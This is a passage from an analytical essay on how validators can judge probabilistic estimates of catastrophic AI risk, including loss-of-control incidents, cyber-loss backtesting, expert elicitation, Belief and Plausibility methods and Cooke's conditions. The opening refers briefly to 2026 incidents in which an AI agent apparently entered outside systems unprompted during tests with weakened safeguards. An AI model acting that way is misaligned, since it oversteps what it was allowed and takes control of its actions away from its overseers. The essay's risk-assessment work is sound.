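The incidents show that any risk model that treated such behaviour as impossible was wrong. Estimating a frequency from them is much harder, because the precursor formula needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks agents ran. If developers disclosed four incidents in a year, the rate would be one in 250,000 if agents ran a million long tasks that year, but one in 25 million if they ran 100 million. The incident count is also doubtful, because it includes only what someone noticed and chose to report. Nuclear operators file event reports with their regulator, but Jackson and colleagues say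 that near misses in AI are not well documented. Participants in their workshop suggested having a trusted third party collect reports, modelled on NASA's system for aviation, and giving legal protection to those who disclose.

The formula also needs the chance that each incident would have ended in catastrophe if more had gone wrong. Nuclear engineers could list the pumps and valves that would still have had to fail for an event to damage the core. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control over AI has no equivalent of the ATT&CK catalogue of attack steps, so one analyst could estimate the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million for the same incident. An incident during a test with weakened safeguards is good evidence of what an agent can and will do under those conditions, but a poor guide to how often similar incidents would happen in ordinary use.

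Forecasts made beforehand would have been more informative. If one expert had given such an incident a 2% chance in 2026 and another 40%, the event would favour the second by 20 to 1. As with the virology test, though, it would not test her beliefs about the step from such an incident to a catastrophe. None of the forecasts in SaferAI's nine models can be scored against this incident, because all nine models start with a human attacker.

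### Checking against cyber losses

Cybercrime causes losses every year, so a modeller can backtest a cyber model by running it for a past year and comparing the result with what happened. This works only for years whose data wasn't used to build the model. SaferAI took its baselines from recent records, so agreement with those records would be very little evidence that its model is accurate.

A model can appear to overestimate or underestimate losses depending on which estimate of real losses it is compared with. Suppose it predicts \$500 million in losses from one type of attack in a year, while one source puts the real losses at \$200 million and another at \$1.5 billion. The prediction is 2.5 times too high by the first estimate and three times too low by the second. Errors within the model can also cancel out. If it assumes three times the true number of attackers and a third of their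 true chance of success, its total will be right, but defence recommendations based on it could be badly wrong. A validator should therefore check the number of attacks, the success rate and the damage per attack separately wherever records allow.

The forecasts with AI are harder to check than the baselines. Losses in 2026 depend partly on what defenders did and which AI systems criminals could get, whereas SaferAI assumed unrestricted access and no new defences. If losses come in below the forecast, SaferAI could fairly answer that the conditions it assumed never held. It would help to publish a second forecast each year for the conditions the modellers actually expect, because actual losses could show that forecast to be wrong. Jackson and colleagues expect that, as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, modellers may be able to measure uplift only through trials with recruited participants.

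### Keeping a list of assumptions

Most parts of a risk model can't be tested on demand, but news will contradict some of them. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence and the level of confidence, so that whoever maintains the model can see which ones a new finding affects. An entry is most useful if it also states in advance what would count against it. For the cases above, a list might look like this:

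| Assumption | What would count against it | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not match top virologists on the troubleshooting test before 2030 | A test result | False since April 2025 |
| A high score on that test means much more success for beginners in the laboratory | A randomised trial | Doubtful for mid-2025 systems, open for newer ones |
| Every attack starts with a human attacker | An agent entering an outside system unprompted | Unsafe since the 2026 incidents |
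| Defenders do not respond to AI-assisted attacks | Security firms' reports of new defences | A simplification, never meant as a forecast |

Useful evidence can come from threat reports, incident databases and developers' logs of how attackers use their systems. The logs are probably the most revealing, but outsiders can't see them without the developer's help, so a validator needs an agreement on access before the risk model goes into use.

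Participants in the workshop did not agree on how often modellers should update a risk model, but they generally preferred updating in response to events to relying on a fixed schedule alone. A much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption would be a reason to reopen the estimate. With only an annual review, the biological risk panel's forecast about the virology test could have stayed in place for most of a year after o3 had proved it wrong.

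## What may a validator conclude about a number that no outcome can refute?

A list of assumptions helps a validator decide when to revisit an estimate, but someone also has to decide what the estimate can be used for now. Some critics say governments shouldn't use estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to point to similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. People have compared extinction from AI with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to use a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands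 of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is to cite the forecaster's track record, which is little help if skill at predicting elections doesn't carry over to AI catastrophes.

Even plentiful data may not help in estimating the probability of the most extreme events. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends the trend in a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks from the deadliest on record to the death of all humanity. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years, a figure titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in death toll, and the extrapolation adds seven more. Over those seven, changing the slope of the trend by 0.5 changes the answer by a factor of about 3,000.

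Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that, under one common scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could reliably show that the one without that floor is better.

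That number is so high mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions are enough. If all the questions are about such rare events, about a thousand are enough. Even a thousand is far more than anyone has for events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the practical conclusion still holds, but it depends more on the shortage of comparable events than on the scoring rules.

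Their last argument, about legitimacy, is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a guess reasonable people can reject doesn't provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor limit this objection to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. A developer can therefore agree with them and still use a risk model to decide whether to release its own AI system.

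### The case for stating a number

Defenders of forecasting reply that policymakers act on beliefs about the future anyway, and that vague words hide those beliefs. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, makes this point in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, where he says that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance, so an expert who uses the phrase is hard to prove wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor make an unquantified forecast themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain.

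Stating probabilities as numbers can also expose inconsistent estimates. Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. She gives a major AI-assisted blackout a 5% chance and says that if one happened, she would raise her estimate of the catastrophe to 1 in 1,000. The probability of both a blackout and a catastrophe would then be 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, which is five times the risk she gave for the catastrophe overall. If she had only called the catastrophe "very unlikely" and the blackout "a warning sign", the contradiction would have been hard to notice.

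Defenders also say that numbers make forecasters accountable. This is a good argument for forecasts of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider worthwhile. It is weaker for forecasts of catastrophe, because short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with long-run risk estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

The two sides disagree most about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke warns that private interests exploit this kind of rule. Tobacco lobbyists, for example, insisted that nobody had *proved* that smoking causes cancer, when the useful question was how much it raises the risk. His warning applies to AI developers too, but researchers could measure the risk from smoking by counting cancers, and there are no AI catastrophes to count. Refusing to act without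 proof and acting on a guess are therefore both risky.

Neither side seems to have given up its main claim. Narayanan and Kapoor said from the start that their objection was empirical and that better evidence could in theory change their minds. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) finds that Kapoor's view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, agree substantially on near-term expectations and policy priorities but disagree fundamentally about the long run. If people with such different views support the same policies, those policies don't depend on settling the disputed probability.

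The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. According to Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the project's researchers have since said that alternative frameworks, including his own, deserve more weight.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But you know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief. Two sides are certainly blank, so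 the evidence against a star is 2/6, and the remaining 4/6 is the Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, which represents the three sides you haven't seen.

An expert can describe any risk with three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for it, the evidence against it, and what she doesn't know. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is 1 minus the second. Lohn calculates the probability as the evidence for divided by the evidence for and against together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, participants who were concerned about AI put the risk of extinction at 25%. Lohn shows that this figure could describe two very different states of mind:

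| Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

Low estimates can be just as ambiguous. In the toy model, expert C's answers give each attempt a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If she knows the defences thoroughly, the Plausibility is also 1 in 100,000. If 90% of her assessment is ignorance, the Belief is 1 in 1,000,000 and the Plausibility is just over 90%. A developer that relies on C's low figure should find out which of these cases applies.

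Asking about ignorance separately might also prevent a mistake that titotal describes. A man who knows little about volcanoes wants to sound humble, so he gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. With a separate question, he could have admitted his ignorance without raising his estimate.

The method becomes less convincing when an analyst combines experts. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. Suppose each expert counts the remaining percentage as evidence against a catastrophe. Multiplying their numbers gives a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 to agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 to agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule treats this conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and scales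 up the rest, so the 0.03 becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.04.

| What the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |

The same two percentages can therefore produce a Belief of 0.03 or 0.32. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Lohn offers another method for experts who have read the same material, and he admits that these techniques can give strange results.

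Cooke's more basic objection is that supporters of many alternatives to probability don't explain what a good answer would be or measure how well their methods perform. If any number is as good as another, he says, people may as well use "Happy Numbers", numbers that make them happy. The criticism also applies to Belief, because observed frequencies can show whether an expert's probabilities are calibrated, but no frequency corresponds to a Belief of 5%. A validator also can't simply check that the frequency falls between Belief and Plausibility, which Lohn warns aren't always bounds on the probability.

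His two practical questions are still worth adding to any elicitation: how strong is the evidence that the event will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? A validator can use the answers to decide what to investigate without putting them into a formula.

### Cooke's four conditions

Under Cooke's own standard, which he calls "rational consensus", the experts agree in advance to accept the combined result as the panel's answer, though they don't have to believe it. In the toy model, if the panel had agreed to average its totals, C would have to accept 0.070 successes a year, 700 times her own estimate. She could withdraw only by showing that the process broke one of four conditions or that the conditions need improving.

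| Condition | What it requires | Can an AI catastrophe estimate meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Every step of the calculation is open and reproducible | Yes |
| Fairness | Nobody prejudges the experts | Yes |
| Neutrality | The method rewards honest answers | Only on questions that someone will score |
| Empirical control | Observations could count against the result | For seed questions and some single steps, but not for the total |

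Full traceability may conflict with security, because a detailed attack scenario could help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues report support at their workshop for sharing general findings widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. A validator would then have to be one of those bodies to see the details.

Equal weights are not neutral, because they let an expert move the average by exaggerating. If A doubled all her answers for the number of successes, the average would almost double too, and no later observation could be used to penalise her.

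Cooke considers empirical control the most important of the four conditions because it applies Karl Popper's idea that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. An AI catastrophe estimate as a whole can't meet this condition, so it isn't a rational consensus in Cooke's sense. He is also impatient with people who claim that validation is impossible, and he has a point about the estimate's parts. A developer that hasn't tested its experts on any seed questions can't excuse this by saying that nobody can test the total.

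### Good enough for ranking safeguards?

The 22 experts at the workshop did not settle which validation standards would be both achievable and sufficient. Jackson and colleagues argue that a risk model doesn't have to predict the future perfectly, as long as it helps people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty. A model can therefore be adequate for one purpose but not another. Setting or enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds, while a lower bound or a rough direction may be enough to rank safeguards. Jackson and colleagues' doubts about thresholds are more credible because several of them build risk models themselves.

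Rankings are often more robust than totals because the same error can affect both options. Suppose one safeguard halves the success rate at step 2 of the toy attack, and another cuts the success rate at step 1 by a fifth. A, B and C must all rank the first safeguard higher, even though their totals differ by a factor of up to 2,000.

This stops working when the safeguards block different routes. Suppose we add back the bribed insider, who makes 1% of attempts succeed, and the developer can afford only one of two safeguards.

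| Expert | Successes prevented per year by halving step 2 | Successes prevented per year by halving insider attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

Expert A prefers the first safeguard, and Experts B and C prefer the second. The ranking depends on the same disputed probabilities as the total, so a validator should check the ranking against each expert's answers before approving it.

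### Five possible verdicts

A validator can still reach a useful conclusion even if they can't tell whether the total is right. Suppose again that the developer has promised not to release its system if the average is above 0.01 successful attacks a year.

| Verdict | When it fits | Example from the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Reject an input | It contradicts another answer or answers the wrong question | A's steps multiply to 0.02, but her direct estimate is 0.1 |
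| Widen a range | The model rules out values that the evidence allows | All three experts assume exactly ten attempts a year |
| Require a measurement | A test of one step could reverse the decision | Step 2 |
| Allow comparisons only | Nothing supports the totals, but the ranking is stable | Two safeguards against the same three-step attack |
| Decline to endorse | The decision depends on a total that nothing supports | A claim that attacks will succeed less than once a century |

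A rejected input must not simply be deleted. If the developer dropped A's answers because of her contradiction, the average would fall to 0.005 and the developer could release the system. While A reconsiders, the validator should calculate the average for both possibilities. It is 0.070 if she keeps her three steps and 0.34 if she keeps her direct estimate. Both are above the limit, so the developer can't use the contradiction as a reason to release the system.

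Widening a range may also leave the decision unchanged. If there could be anywhere from 3 to 100 attempts a year, the average ranges from 0.02 to 0.70, and even the lowest value is above the limit.

A measurement is most useful if the validator first works out which result would change the decision. If all three experts accepted a measured success rate for step 2, the average would fall below the limit at any rate under about 5%. Security testers could support a rate that low, at the usual 95% confidence level, with 59 independent practice attempts and no successes. Unlike a direct test of the total, this experiment is feasible. The testers would have to start from the position an attacker reaches after step 1, use the AI system, and be as skilled as the attackers who get that far. The experts would still have to judge whether the exercise resembled a real attack.

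A validator can decline to endorse an estimate without claiming that it is false. That doesn't determine what the developer should do, so someone has to decide in advance what happens when no estimate is good enough. A developer that has promised to stay below a limit should have to show that it does, and it should hold its system back until it can. A government that wants to ban other people's systems needs its own justification, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Validators have no special authority to choose between these defaults, so they should state which one applies.

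### The authority of a passed review

The most serious objection to reviewing these numbers is that a review can make a weak number look strong. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission put her probability of AI doom at 15% and considered this optimistic. A figure "validated" by an independent body would probably be even easier to misuse. A developer could quote the approval and leave out the conditions, and few readers would look them up.

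The best reply is that these numbers already influence people without any review. If nobody examines them, a careful estimate and a careless one look equally respectable, whereas a validator can publicly discredit the careless one. But this works only if validators sometimes refuse to approve a model. A body that has approved every model it has seen gives readers little reason to trust its next approval, especially if developers pay it. Jackson and colleagues report the view that an organisation shouldn't provide services to a developer and later audit it, and they list randomly assigning evaluators as a topic for research.

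Validators can also choose how to word their published findings. "The validated risk is 0.07 attacks a year" is easy to misuse. A safer statement would be "The panel's average is above the developer's limit, and would fall below it only if expert A's total were at least ten times too high. No observation has confirmed any of the three experts' totals." A journalist could still shorten this to one number, but the developer couldn't honestly claim that the validator had confirmed it.
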